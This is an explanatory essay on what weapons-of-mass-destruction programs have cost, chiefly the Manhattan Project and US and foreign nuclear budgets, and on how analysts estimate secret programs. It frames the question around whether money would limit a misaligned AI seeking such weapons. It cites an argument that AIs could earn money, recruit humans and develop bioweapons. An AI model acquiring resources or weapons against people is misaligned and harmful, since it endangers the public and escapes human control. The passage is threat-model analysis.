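# What Weapons-of-Mass-Destruction Programs Cost, and What an AI Would Need

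## What counts as the budget of a weapons program, and why does it matter for AI?

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Governments have built nearly all of them, mostly in secret, and auditors, historians and intelligence agencies have since tried to work out what the programs cost. One religious sect, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, paid for its own chemical and biological programs in the 1990s. Published figures range from millions of dollars to trillions, partly because the weapons differ and in good part because people count different things. People have long used these figures to judge roughly which countries could afford such weapons. The figures are also relevant to the newer question of whether a lack of money would stop an AI system that sought such weapons.

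### Three weapons, three kinds of organisation

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), and making it has taken heavy industry. Centrifuges or other industrial processes enrich uranium by raising its share of the fissile isotope, and nuclear reactors produce plutonium. The United States enriched its uranium at three plants and made its plutonium at two reactor sites, and about 600,000 people worked in its weapons facilities, according to Stephen Schwartz, who directed a four-year Brookings Institution study of American nuclear spending. *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, called obtaining fissile material the greatest single obstacle that most countries would face.

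Chemical weapons are poisons, and the programs that make them have looked much like chemical companies, with a production plant, chemists and chemical engineers, plus a plant for filling munitions. Most of the equipment has civilian uses. Armies have needed chemical agents in bulk because they are far less lethal by weight than nuclear or biological weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment questioned whether chemical weapons should count as weapons of mass destruction.

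Biological weapons spread disease-causing microorganisms or toxins produced by living things. Making them has required microbiologists, and laboratories and fermentation plants much like those of the pharmaceutical industry. The Office of Technology Assessment expected production to need less investment than for chemical weapons, and thought the main difficulty would be turning the product into a working weapon.

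The same analysts put rough prices on all three.

| Weapon | What the estimate covers | 1993 dollars | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, made openly | Cheapest route to one bomb a year, with no international controls | About $200 million | About $450 million |
| Nuclear, made secretly | A larger program, with no assurance of success | $2 billion to $10 billion | $4.5 billion to $22 billion |
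| Chemical | Hundreds of tons of agent | Tens of millions | 2.2 times as much |
| Biological | Enough for a large arsenal | Possibly under $10 million | Possibly under $22 million |

These figures are projections from more than thirty years ago, not records of actual spending. The biological figure in particular relies on a judgement that competent staff were widely available and that familiar agents needed no sophisticated research. The rows also measure different things: one bomb a year, a stock sufficient for a war, and an arsenal of unstated size. The ranking, which puts nuclear weapons far above the other two, is probably more reliable than any of the numbers.

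### Then-year and constant dollars

Then-year dollars measure spending in the prices of the year the money was spent. Constant dollars adjust that spending for inflation to the prices of one stated year. *Inflation Adjustments*, a guide from GAO, the US government's audit office, explains that this adjustment allows comparison across years.

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, cost $1.89 billion in dollars of the time through December 1945, according to the Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. That is roughly $35 billion in 2025 dollars, since prices rose about 18.3-fold between 1944, the year of heaviest spending, and 2025. The US consumer price index was 17.6 in 1944 (Minneapolis Fed, *Consumer Price Index, 1913*) and 322.01 in 2025 (*US CPI*).

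The choice of price index can change the estimate considerably. The Brookings Institution converts the same spending to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, which implies that prices rose 11.4-fold between 1944 and 1996. Consumer prices rose only 8.9-fold, so Brookings evidently used another index. Adjusting its 1996 figure to 2025 by consumer prices would give about $44 billion, a quarter more than converting the original spending directly. Neither index is wrong, but consumer prices track what households buy, which doesn't include items such as reactors. Mixing the two indexes produces a number with no clear meaning, so it is best to leave the Brookings figures in 1996 dollars and note that consumer prices have roughly doubled since.

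### The parts of a budget

Spending on a weapons program falls into five parts. Research covers science, design and testing. Material production covers building and running the plants that make fissile material, chemical agent or microorganisms. Weapon building turns the material into a bomb, shell or warhead. Delivery systems are the aircraft, missiles, submarines or guns that carry the weapon to a target. Upkeep covers guarding, maintaining and replacing all of this for as long as the owner keeps it.

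How the money divides among the five depends heavily on how old the program is. The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, spent about 84 percent of its money on the two sites that produced fissile material and about 4 percent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. By Schwartz's account, the United States incurred costs of about $5.8 trillion for nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars and including estimated future bills for waste and dismantling. Delivery systems accounted for the largest share of that total, 56 percent, followed by defences against nuclear attack at 16 percent and command, communications and intelligence at 14 percent. Developing, testing and building the bombs and warheads accounted for 7 percent, or $409 billion.

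A delivery system can cost far more than the weapons it carries. The Brookings Institution's *What Nuclear Weapons Delivery Systems Really Cost* gives a rough average, in 1996 dollars, of $4.9 million for a nuclear gravity bomb and $2.6 billion for the B-2 bomber, which can carry sixteen of them, so one aircraft cost as much as about 530 bombs.

Upkeep is now the largest single item in the American nuclear weapons budget. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that American plans would cost $946 billion over ten years, in the dollars of each future year. That total includes $357 billion to operate and sustain the forces and their supporting activities, and $309 billion to modernise the delivery systems and the weapons they carry. Neither sum covers the problems a group would face in trying to make its first weapon.

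### Why totals do not compare

Schwartz calculates that the United States spent an average of nearly $98 billion a year on its nuclear arsenal between 1940 and 1996. The Congressional Budget Office projects about $95 billion a year for 2025 to 2034. The two figures are similar only by coincidence. Schwartz's is in 1996 dollars, and consumer prices have since doubled. It also includes air defence, missile defence and civil defence. The Budget Office's figure excludes missile defence, the dismantling of retired weapons, the cleanup of old production sites and a share of the Pentagon's general overheads.

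A weapons budget can change substantially depending on what it includes, even within a single study of a single year. The Brookings Institution's *Estimated 1998 Spending on U.S. Nuclear Weapons and Weapons-Related Programs* puts the cost of operational nuclear forces at $24.8 billion ($49 billion in 2025 dollars). Including cleanup and compensation left over from the Cold War, missile defence and programs to reduce foreign threats raises the total to $35.1 billion ($69 billion), about 40 percent more.

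Many American aircraft, ships and guns could fire either nuclear or conventional weapons, and the government never separated the costs. In the study described in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998), researchers assigned 15 percent of the cost of general-purpose forces to the nuclear mission, which came to $1.2 trillion. Reasonable people could have chosen 20 percent, which would have added $400 billion, about as much as the entire cost of developing and building the warheads. Schwartz calls this share the biggest unknown in the study and suspects that it was much higher in the 1950s and 1960s, perhaps near half. Any dual-use program raises the same difficulty, including one that shares a plant with a pesticide or vaccine maker.

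A program's apparent cost also depends on whose accounts are counted. For most of the Cold War the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, paid for American warheads, while the armed services paid for the missiles and aircraft. To the services the warheads were "free goods", as Schwartz puts it. The Army's accounts alone would therefore show the cost of its launchers but not of their warheads. The Manhattan Project has a smaller gap of this kind. The Brookings Institution's figure leaves out $76 million (about $1.4 billion in 2025 dollars) that the Army Air Forces spent on modifying 46 bombers and training the unit that dropped the bombs. Without that spending, the United States could not have delivered the two working weapons it had in August 1945.

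Finally, a budget is a plan, and its estimates can be far too low. In 2020 the Pentagon expected its new land-based missile, Sentinel, to cost $78 billion. By July 2024 the estimate had risen to $141 billion. Both figures are in 2020 dollars (about $97 billion and $175 billion in 2025 dollars). According to the Congressional Budget Office, most of the recent growth came from silos, launch centres and the changeover from the old missile, rather than the new missile itself. Sentinel has published accounts and a legal duty to report overruns. Outsiders have only fragments of information about secret programs, so errors of that size in their estimates would not be surprising.

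### A first weapon, an arsenal and an attack

Even with the scope settled, the cost of a nuclear weapon can mean the cost of a first weapon, an arsenal or a single attack. The cost of a first weapon covers nearly everything that must come before any weapon can exist, including research, plants, training and failed approaches. The cost of an arsenal adds production in quantity, delivery systems and decades of upkeep. The cost of a single attack may be very small if the attacker already owns a weapon. Otherwise, it is close to the cost of a first weapon.

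In economists' terms, program cost is everything spent on a weapons effort, including research, plants, failed approaches and operations. Marginal cost is the extra cost of one more weapon or attack once the facilities and staff exist.

The average cost of a weapon can differ enormously from the cost of building one more. The Brookings Institution divides the wartime spending on the American bomb by the four devices produced by August 1945 and gets an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. Adjusting the original wartime spending for consumer prices gives an average of over $8 billion in 2025 dollars. Neither figure is much use for estimating the cost of a fifth bomb, because the plants were already running.

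By the late 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission had published something close to a marginal price for a nuclear device, because it hoped to interest industry in using nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals. *Industrial Development*, a Commission text from that effort, put the cost of making and firing a device at between $500,000 and $1 million in small numbers, and substantially less in bulk. *Excavation with Nuclear Explosives*, a 1963 article by Johnson, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, gives the same range for the explosive alone. That range is roughly $5 million to $11 million in 2025 dollars.

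The quoted price is about a thousand times lower than the wartime average. Some of the difference reflects better designs and a decade of mass production, so it is not a pure measure of marginal cost. Most of the rest arises because the canal builders were not asked to pay for the laboratories and plants that had made the offer possible, a program cost the state had already paid. The Commission listed fabrication, placing and firing the device, and safety studies as covered by the price.

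An average over a long production run falls somewhere between the two. The United States built more than 70,000 warheads for $409 billion in 1996 dollars, or about $5.8 million each, including research and plants. Nobody could have built a first bomb for that amount, and a low cost per weapon usually means the owner made many of them.

### The question about AI

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that a large population of AI systems could become dangerous with only roughly human skills. They could earn money, for instance by trading in financial markets, and recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them. He lists developing biological weapons among the things they might do next. He assumes the AIs are hostile, leaves the question of why to other work, and describes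 his more detailed scenarios as speculative. He does not estimate the cost of any weapon.

The history of weapons spending can at least address whether lack of money would stop a misaligned AI that sought nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An AI planning a single attack would not need most of what the United States bought with its $5.8 trillion, such as a fleet of submarines and forty years of maintenance. But it could not count on paying only the marginal cost of a weapon, because that price is available only to someone who already has the plants and the staff, or who can get a finished weapon from someone who does.

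Past budgets might help estimate what an AI would need because they record what real organisations paid, including for dead ends, while most other estimates describe hypothetical programs. They might also mislead, because nearly all the spenders were states, whose budgets for these programs left out the value of their territory, secrecy and legal immunity, and because spending does not show that a lack of money was what limited an organisation.

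## How can the cost of a secret program be estimated?

Governments rarely publish the cost of a secret weapons program, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. Researchers reconstruct spending from archives and accounts, add up the cost of known facilities and staff, assume the program took some share of the military budget, or rely on what officials and defectors report. Published totals often mix these methods, each of which tends to produce different errors.

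### Archives and accounts

Where records survive, the method that comes closest to what an organisation actually paid starts from the ledgers of every agency that took part. Researchers pick out the entries that belong to the weapons program, remove sums that appear twice because one agency paid another, adjust each year's spending for inflation, and add up the results.

Estimates of a secret program's cost go wrong mainly by leaving out expenses. A ledger covers only what its owner paid for, so the usual total for the Manhattan Project excludes the Army Air Forces' bombers. Some governments also hid military spending on purpose. More than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, the economic historian Mark Harrison wrote in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (2003) that concealment had left no good measures of Soviet military spending.

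The CIA faced this problem when estimating the cost of Soviet military research. Its analysts started from published Soviet figures for "science" and a total that a Soviet official had cited in 1975, then tried to remove overlaps and civilian work. *Methods for Estimating the Costs of Soviet Defense Activities*, a CIA memorandum on the agency's practice as of December 1976, describes these as its lowest-confidence estimates. The same difficulty arises with any weapons program hidden in a civilian science budget.

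### Facilities and staff

When accounts are missing, analysts can estimate a program's cost by counting its physical parts. The CIA did this for most of Soviet defence, using what it called a "building block" method. Analysts listed the components of the Soviet forces, such as missiles, ships, bases and men. They estimated the number of each, multiplied it by a unit cost, and added up the results in a computer model with 45 expenditure accounts. Sometimes they knew enough about a weapon to estimate what the Soviet design would cost to build in an American factory. More often they used formulas based on the costs of American weapons, or took the price of the nearest American equivalent.

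Unit prices are usually the weakest part of an estimate. The counts can also be unreliable, since they depend on finding the sites. For its construction estimates, the CIA sampled about 95 percent of missile and nuclear storage sites, but 5 percent or less of ground-force facilities. A biological laboratory that resembles a vaccine plant would be even harder to count.

*The Price of Nonconventional Security* (Asim Bashir Khan, 2016), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, applies a simpler version of this method to Pakistan. It adds three sums for 2014–15: $600.2 million for the agencies involved, $171.7 million for nuclear-related imports and $380.8 million for staff (about $815 million, $233 million and $517 million in 2025 dollars). The agencies' budgets include civil nuclear power. Nearly three-quarters of the imports fall under a customs code that covers industrial dryers and filters as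 well as centrifuges, so much of the import spending may be unrelated to uranium.

The staff figure assumes 120,000 people at average military pay, or about $3,200 each. An earlier estimate by Hari Sud, which Khan also quotes, allowed $2 billion for 12,000 scientists and engineers over nine years, or about $18,500 each per year. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly thirteen times as much per person. Scientists earn more than the average soldier, but probably not thirteen times as much. Neither estimate is based on payroll records.

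### An assumed share of military spending

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) publishes yearly estimates of what each nuclear-armed state spends on nuclear weapons. For states that reveal little, it often multiplies total military spending by an assumed nuclear share: 4 percent for China, 5 percent for Israel, 10 percent for Pakistan and 6 percent for North Korea. ICAN's *Premeditated* (2026) estimates North Korea's nuclear spending for 2025 at $656 million.

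The calculation starts from the South Korean central bank's estimate of North Korea's gross national income in 2024, which was 44.4 trillion South Korean won. ICAN assumes that the military took 35 percent of this, or 15.5 trillion won (about $11 billion), and that nuclear weapons took 6 percent of the military's share, or 932.4 billion won. That last sum is the $656 million. (The report misprints the military total as 1.55 trillion won, but the slip does not affect the result.)

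The 35 percent comes from the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean state think tank. North Korean Economy Watch's *DPRK military spending estimated at US$8.7b, but rumors of problems grow* (2011) reproduces the institute's figures for 2009: military spending of $8.77 billion, against the $570 million North Korea had announced, and national income of $25 billion. (In 2025 dollars, these are about $13 billion, $860 million and $38 billion.) Dividing $8.77 billion by $25 billion gives 35 percent. But the institute converted military spending at purchasing power parity, an exchange rate meant to reflect what money buys in each country. It apparently converted national income at the ordinary rate for the South Korean won, so the two figures are not in comparable dollars.

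The 6 percent figure comes from Blair and Brown (2011), *World Spending on Nuclear Weapons Surpasses $1 Trillion Per Decade*, a study for the disarmament group Global Zero. They put the core cost of North Korea's program at $500 million a year (about $720 million in 2025 dollars) without showing a calculation. They then noted that this was about 6 percent of North Korea's military spending, which they took to be $8.8 billion, evidently from the same South Korean estimate. They warned that any figure for North Korea had wide margins of error.

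So the 6 percent is not independent evidence of how North Korea divides its budget. When ICAN multiplies the two shares, the military estimate cancels out:

($500 million ÷ $8.77 billion) × ($8.77 billion ÷ $25 billion) = $500 million ÷ $25 billion = 2 percent of national income

In effect, the 2025 figure is Global Zero's $500 million, scaled up by the growth in South Korea's estimate of North Korean income, plus about $30 million from rounding 5.7 percent up to 6. An error in the 2009 military estimate would cause offsetting errors in the two shares, but an error in the $500 million would carry through to the 2025 figure.

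Other sources give lower figures for the military's share of the economy. The CIA World Factbook, in a copy preserved by PRIA Technologies, put military spending at 20 to 30 percent of GDP between 2010 and 2020. Kazinform's *N. Korea ranks №1 in military spending as percentage of GDP* reports that a US State Department report gave 13.4 to 23.3 percent for 2007 to 2017, depending on how the currency was converted. The table changes the inputs one at a time and then together, treating GDP and national income as roughly equal.

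| Inputs | Nuclear spending, 2025 |
|---|---|
| ICAN's: military 35% of income, nuclear 6% of military | $656 million |
| Either share half as large | $328 million |
| Either share half as large again | $984 million |
| Both shares half as large | $164 million |
| Both shares half as large again | $1.48 billion |
| Military share of 20% to 30% (World Factbook) | $375 million to $562 million |
| Military share of 13.4% to 23.3% (State Department) | $251 million to $437 million |

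The main error in this method is to borrow a share from another time or place and hold it fixed. ICAN's shares for the nine nuclear-armed states range from 3 percent to 14 percent. The share can be much higher while a country is building its first weapons. Blair and Brown say that France once spent as much as 30 percent of its defence budget on nuclear weapons. In 2011 they wrote that North Korea had conducted two nuclear tests and had enough plutonium for up to a dozen bombs. ICAN now cites an estimate of 60 weapons, so North Korea's nuclear share has probably risen above 6 percent since then.

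With both shares fixed, the estimate changes only with national income and the exchange rate, so it can rise or fall without any new information about the weapons. ICAN used the same two shares to get $620 million for 2019 (about $780 million in 2025 dollars), according to Lim's *North Korea Estimated to Spend $620 Million on Nuclear Development*. In July 2026, The Korea Times (2026) reported a newer estimate of North Korean income, $33.79 billion for 2025, which gives about $710 million with the same formula.

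### Officials and defectors

People who worked inside a program may know costs that no outsider can observe. To use their figures, a researcher has to establish what job the person held, which costs the figure covers, which year's money it is in, and whether any independent record agrees. The main source of error is scope, because people seldom say exactly which costs they are including. Many also have reasons to exaggerate or understate the total.

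A.Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment work, reportedly said that his laboratory's annual budget in 1990 was $20 million to $25 million (about $49 million to $62 million in 2025 dollars), which covers only one part of the program. He also put a missile deal with North Korea at under $50 million, while a chronology that Asim Bashir Khan cites gives $200 million for the missile technology. Official budgets can be just as incomplete. A South Korean ministry official, quoted by North Korean Economy Watch, said that one of North Korea's announced defence budgets covered only maintenance, not new weapons or investment.

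Secret sources can still be the best evidence available. In the mid-1970s the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending, based partly on covertly obtained cost data, Business Week reported. Much of what outsiders believe about the Soviet biological program comes from defectors such as Ken Alibek, whose figures need the same checks.

### Turning a closed economy into dollars

A correct count of plants and people can still produce a misleading dollar figure. In a closed economy, the government sets the official exchange rate, which may be far from any rate at which people actually trade. The state can also pay very low wages and take land, materials and labour without paying for them.

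Figures for state pay in North Korea show how widely cost estimates can differ. 38 North's *Why and How Estimates of North Korean GDP* (2024) cites a former diplomat who said he earned the equivalent of $500 a month in Cuba but $0.30 a month at home, or less than $4 a year. ICAN, citing a salary website, puts the average state worker's pay at $1,393 a year. A thousand state employees would cost about $1.4 million a year at ICAN's figure, but less than $4,000 at the diplomat's.

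The national income figure behind ICAN's estimate has the opposite problem. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, values North Korean output at South Korean prices, and its *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2022* (2023) warns against comparing the results directly with other countries' figures. 38 North argues that this method overstates the size of the North's economy because it counts forced or barely paid labour as if it were fully paid.

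The same issue was central to a long argument over Soviet defence spending. The CIA's *Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1970-79* (1980) put the cost of Soviet defence activities in 1979 at about $165 billion, roughly 50 percent more than the American total of $108 billion (about $730 billion and $480 billion in 2025 dollars). The Soviet figure was an estimate of what it would have cost the United States to build, man and run the Soviet forces. Analysts priced Soviet soldiers at American rates of pay, and those pay costs made up about 35 percent of the Soviet total over the decade. Critics at Defense and the National Interest pointed out that every American military pay rise therefore increased estimated Soviet spending.

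Countries use more of whatever is cheap at home, so pricing one country's choices at another's prices makes those choices look more expensive than they were. Economists call this the index number problem. The Soviet Union, for example, used a great many soldiers, and a CIA report quoted in a 1977 newspaper article on Papers Past said that Soviet planners facing American prices would undoubtedly have chosen a cheaper mix. When the CIA ran the comparison in rubles, the Soviet lead in spending fell to about 30 percent. Leaving uniformed personnel out of the dollar comparison lowered it only to 40 percent, so soldiers' pay inflated the lead but did not explain most of it.

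The CIA said openly that dollar costs did not measure actual Soviet spending, and it conceded in an internal memo that people sometimes misused the comparison. In *Politics, Military Spending, and the National Welfare*, Holzman (1994) writes that reviewers for the House intelligence committee concluded that the agency's methods had made its estimates too high, and he thought the reviewers were too lenient. The dollar method estimated what the same forces would cost in America, which was a reasonable thing to ask, but it was a poor guide to the burden on the Soviet economy.

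Market exchange rates can mislead in the other direction. War on the Rocks noted that they made Russia's recent military budget look about the size of Britain's, although Russia was maintaining over a million personnel and buying far more equipment. For a secret weapons program, the local price is what the state gave up. The price at foreign wages is closer to what an outsider would pay, including an AI or a group without a state's power to conscript workers.

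### A conversion error

In 1975 Pakistan's prime minister received a request for $450 million to build uranium plants and start designing a weapon. Asim Bashir Khan converts this to $17.2 billion in 2015 dollars, 38 times the original sum. American consumer prices rose only about 4.4-fold over that period, so the right figure is about $2 billion (about $2.7 billion in 2025 dollars). He appears to have applied an index of Pakistani prices to a sum already in dollars. Prices rose much faster in rupees than in dollars, but the rupee also lost most of its value against the dollar, which his method ignores.

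To adjust for inflation, the same paper multiplies a 1990 sum by 12 and sums from the 1960s by 96. Based on American prices, the multipliers should be 1.8 and between 7 and 8. The paper uses the inflated totals to cast doubt on A.Q. Khan's figure for his laboratory. That comparison would be weak even with correct conversions, because the totals are the cost of building several facilities, while Khan's figure is one laboratory's yearly budget. Readers can catch conversion errors like these by dividing the converted sum by the original and checking the result against a price index for the same currency.

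### Estimates for an imaginary program

Some analysts avoid the problem of secrecy by estimating the cost of a hypothetical program, as the Office of Technology Assessment did in 1993. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The office estimated that a nuclear program would cost $200 million if it were open and $2 billion or more if it were secret.

Pakistan's 1975 request comes to about $1.2 billion in 1993 dollars, which falls between the two figures. It was an opening request, not a record of spending, and such requests tend to be low. Still, it suggests that the $200 million figure has little bearing on a country that must work in secret.

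### How far to trust the figures that follow

Agreement between two estimates is reassuring only if they use different inputs. Asim Bashir Khan says his total for Pakistan validates Blair and Brown's, but he used their staff numbers. The scale below is a rough judgement based on the kind of evidence available for each case, and better records could move a case up the scale.

| Confidence | Main evidence | Likely error | Cases |
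|---|---|---|---|
| High | Surviving accounts of known scope | About a quarter, mostly from the choice of price index and scope | Manhattan Project |
| Fair | Investigators' findings on plants, purchases and staff | Up to a factor of two | Iraq, Aum Shinrikyo |
| Low | Partial budgets, official claims and difficult currency conversions | A factor of two or three | Soviet bomb, Pakistan |
| Very low | An assumed share, or a few insiders' accounts | A factor of three or more | North Korea, Soviet biological weapons |

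## Where did the Manhattan Project's two billion dollars go?

The Manhattan Project left unusually good accounts. The costs below run to the end of 1945, and Brookings took them from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. The last column, from the same history, shows how much of each cost was counted as plant rather than operations. The conversion to 2025 dollars treats all spending as 1944 dollars, because nobody seems to know what each site spent in each year.

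| Site or item | Wartime dollars (millions) | 2025 dollars (billions) | Share of total | Counted as plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (total) | 1,188.4 | 21.7 | 63% | 74% |
| – K-25, uranium enrichment | 512.2 | 9.4 | 27% | 89% |
| – Y-12, uranium enrichment | 477.6 | 8.7 | 25% | 63% |
| – Headquarters and central utilities | 156.0 | 2.9 | 8% | 65% |
| – Clinton Laboratories, research | 26.9 | 0.5 | 1% | 44% |
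| – S-50, uranium enrichment | 15.7 | 0.3 | 1% | 68% |
| Hanford, Washington, plutonium | 390.1 | 7.1 | 21% | 87% |
| Special operating materials, mostly uranium | 103.4 | 1.9 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico, weapon design | 74.1 | 1.4 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | 69.7 | 1.3 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 0.7 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 26.8 | 0.5 | 1% | 59% |
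| Total | 1,889.6 | 34.6 | 100% | 73% |

Ninety percent of the money, about $1,709 million, went to sites and supplies for producing nuclear materials. This total includes Oak Ridge, Hanford, the special materials and the heavy water plants, which made a backup material for the plutonium reactors.

That figure slightly overstates production's share. Oak Ridge's total includes a research laboratory, and its headquarters and utilities line seems to cover a whole town. The Army planned the town for 13,000 people, but by April 1945 it held about 78,000, including those in its construction camps. Leaving out both lines lowers the share to 81 percent. But the plants needed some of those utilities, so the true share is probably between the two figures.

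The totals look reliable. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, reported spending of $1,493 million up to 31 March 1945 (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). Monthly figures from the official history add up to almost exactly the same sum. The historian Stan Norris posted those figures under Alex Wellerstein's article *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). By the end of 1945, they exceed the total in the site-by-site table by about $21 million, or 1 percent.

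### Industry rather than science

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than scientific research. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), he rounds the share of the money spent on plants for fissile material to 80 percent, yet popular histories focus mostly on Los Alamos. He suggests that stories about physicists are more fun to tell than stories about very large buildings. Secrecy also contributed, since the government could easily release the basic physics but withheld the chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering.

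Nearly three-quarters of the spending counts as plant, from which Wellerstein concludes that the United States was mainly buying a system for producing weapons, rather than three bombs. The official history does not define "plant", but his best guess is that it covers construction and other one-off costs. Plant makes up 91 percent of research and development spending, which supports that guess, because most research spending cannot have been on buildings. It is safest to read the three-quarters as the cost of preparing to produce weapons.

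German scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, but their program never came close to industrial production. He thinks this mattered much more than any particular error in their physics.

The argument is persuasive about where the money went, but cost is a poor measure of difficulty. In April 1945, with about $1.5 billion already spent, Groves told the Secretary of War that unsolved scientific problems had ended hopes of a plutonium bomb that spring. Los Alamos was responsible for those problems, and Hanford's plutonium could not be used in a bomb until the laboratory solved them, even though it accounted for only 4 percent of the budget.

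### Why the project paid for several routes

At the start of 1942, nobody knew which method of making fissile material would work. James Conant, a chemist and one of the program's leaders, counted five and called them "horses" in a race, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*. He hoped one would pull ahead by July. Even if work on all five had to continue until the end of the year, he expected the research to cost only $10 million to $17 million (about $200 million to $340 million in 2025 dollars).

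In May 1942 the program's scientific leaders could not tell which method of producing fissile material was most promising, so they recommended taking four of them to pilot plants and full production planning, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010). In November they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing in trials, before anyone had built a plant for it. That left two ways of enriching uranium, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, and the reactors that would make plutonium.

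Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime science effort, told the administration in December that it did "not seem safe" to narrow the choice further (Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*). Groves later explained that the planners had expected at least one of the three methods to run into unsolvable problems. In the end all three worked, and none was so much better that he could safely abandon the others.

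Trying several methods became very expensive only when the project moved from the laboratory to production. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran the research phase, received $14.6 million for the bomb, less than 1 percent of the eventual total. K-25, Y-12 and Hanford, the plants for the three remaining methods, cost $1.38 billion (about $25 billion in 2025 dollars). In peacetime, the sensible course would have been to keep testing the methods in the laboratory until one proved best.

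Oak Ridge's enrichment plants and town cost about $1.16 billion, or 61 percent of the total. Since Hanford's plutonium alone would have been enough for a bomb, that figure is better read as an upper limit on what the project spent on insurance than as an estimate of waste. In April 1945 Groves was still basing his plans on the uranium bomb because it was more certain than the plutonium bomb. By then the enrichment plants had also stopped being alternatives to one another, as Oak Ridge was starting to use its diffusion plants to supply partly enriched uranium to Y-12, which finished the enrichment.

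The heavy water plants are a clearer example of insurance. The project built them in case the graphite it had chosen for its reactors proved unsuitable. The graphite worked, and the project made no large-scale use of the heavy water during the war.

### The price of speed

According to Gosling, by the spring of 1942 the program had a clear goal and plenty of money but too little time. Its managers therefore spent money to save time. They skipped the pilot-plant stage, against normal manufacturing practice, and fixed the designs of full-size plants before the research was finished. As a result, the plants shut down intermittently and needed constant troubleshooting once trial runs began.

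At Y-12, for example, contractors broke ground in February 1943, a month before the project settled the design. Builders soon needed blueprints faster than the engineers could draw them, and work on a second stage of the plant began before it was formally authorised. In July, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much fissile material as previously estimated. Ernest Lawrence, the physicist behind Y-12's electromagnetic method, immediately pressed for more production units.

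Haste and remote sites also made it hard to keep workers. Wellerstein reports that average monthly turnover among construction workers was 20 percent at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge. Of those who resigned at Hanford, 13 percent blamed working conditions and only 2 percent complained about wages, so higher pay might not have helped much.

The early cost estimates were far too low. In November 1941 a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million (about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion in 2025 dollars). In his December 1942 report, Bush estimated that the whole program, including operations, would cost around $400 million (about $7.9 billion). The table compares his construction estimates with the project's actual spending on plant through the end of 1945. Multiplying the wartime figures by 18 to 20 converts them to 2025 dollars.

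| Item | Estimate, December 1942 | Spent by end of 1945 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25) | $150 million | $458 million | 3.1 |
| Plutonium (Hanford) | $100 million | $340 million | 3.4 |
| Electromagnetic (Y-12) | $10 million | $301 million | 30 |
| Heavy water | $20 million | $16 million | 0.8 |
| Whole program, with operations | About $400 million | $1,890 million | 4.7 |

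K-25 and Hanford are better tests of overspending than Y-12, and each cost more than three times its estimate. The Y-12 ratio is not a fair measure because the estimate was for a small plant that Bush already expected to grow. Bush warned that too many factors were unknown to estimate the total even approximately. In 1945 Groves conceded that reasonable advance estimates had been impossible.

Hardly anyone outside the project could challenge the numbers. Bush had told Roosevelt that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (quoted in *Origins of the nuclear black budget*, 2011). Groves later listed only seven members of Congress who had been told the project's general purpose.

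It is impossible to say how much of the overrun came from haste, because the accounts don't record that cost separately. A slower project would still have faced unfamiliar technology and a rising estimate of the material needed, but it could have dropped methods earlier and built fewer things twice.

### What did one bomb cost?

The Brookings average of $5 billion per device, in 1996 dollars, divides the whole cost of the plants among four devices: the one tested in New Mexico in July 1945, the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a fourth that the United States never used. In dollars of the time, that is about $1.75 billion divided by four.

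The plants went on producing for years, and Groves's April 1945 memorandum gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In it, he forecast total spending of $2,842 million by the end of June 1946 if the war lasted that long. His schedule for further bombs implies about 36 bombs by that date.

| What is counted | Wartime dollars per bomb | 2025 dollars per bomb |
|---|---|---|
| All spending to August 1945, over four devices | $440 million | $8 billion |
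| All forecast spending to June 1946, over 36 bombs | $79 million | $1.4 billion |
| Forecast spending from July 1945 to June 1946 only, over the same 36 bombs | $25 million | $450 million |

The last row is the closest to a marginal cost, though it includes $195 million of construction. These are planned figures from a man whose earlier schedules had slipped, and the war ended before anyone could test them. Still, the first figure is nearly eighteen times the last, mostly because of how the cost of the plants is allocated.

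The average also combines two very different costs. By August 1945 the enrichment plants, which cost roughly $1 billion, had supplied uranium for only the Hiroshima bomb. Hanford, which cost about two-fifths as much, had supplied the plutonium for both the test device and the Nagasaki bomb.

A firm marginal cost for these early bombs may be impossible to calculate. Wellerstein wrote in reply to a reader that he had discussed the question at length with Schwartz, and that nobody at the time seemed to have tracked the necessary information.

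### A small part of a very large war

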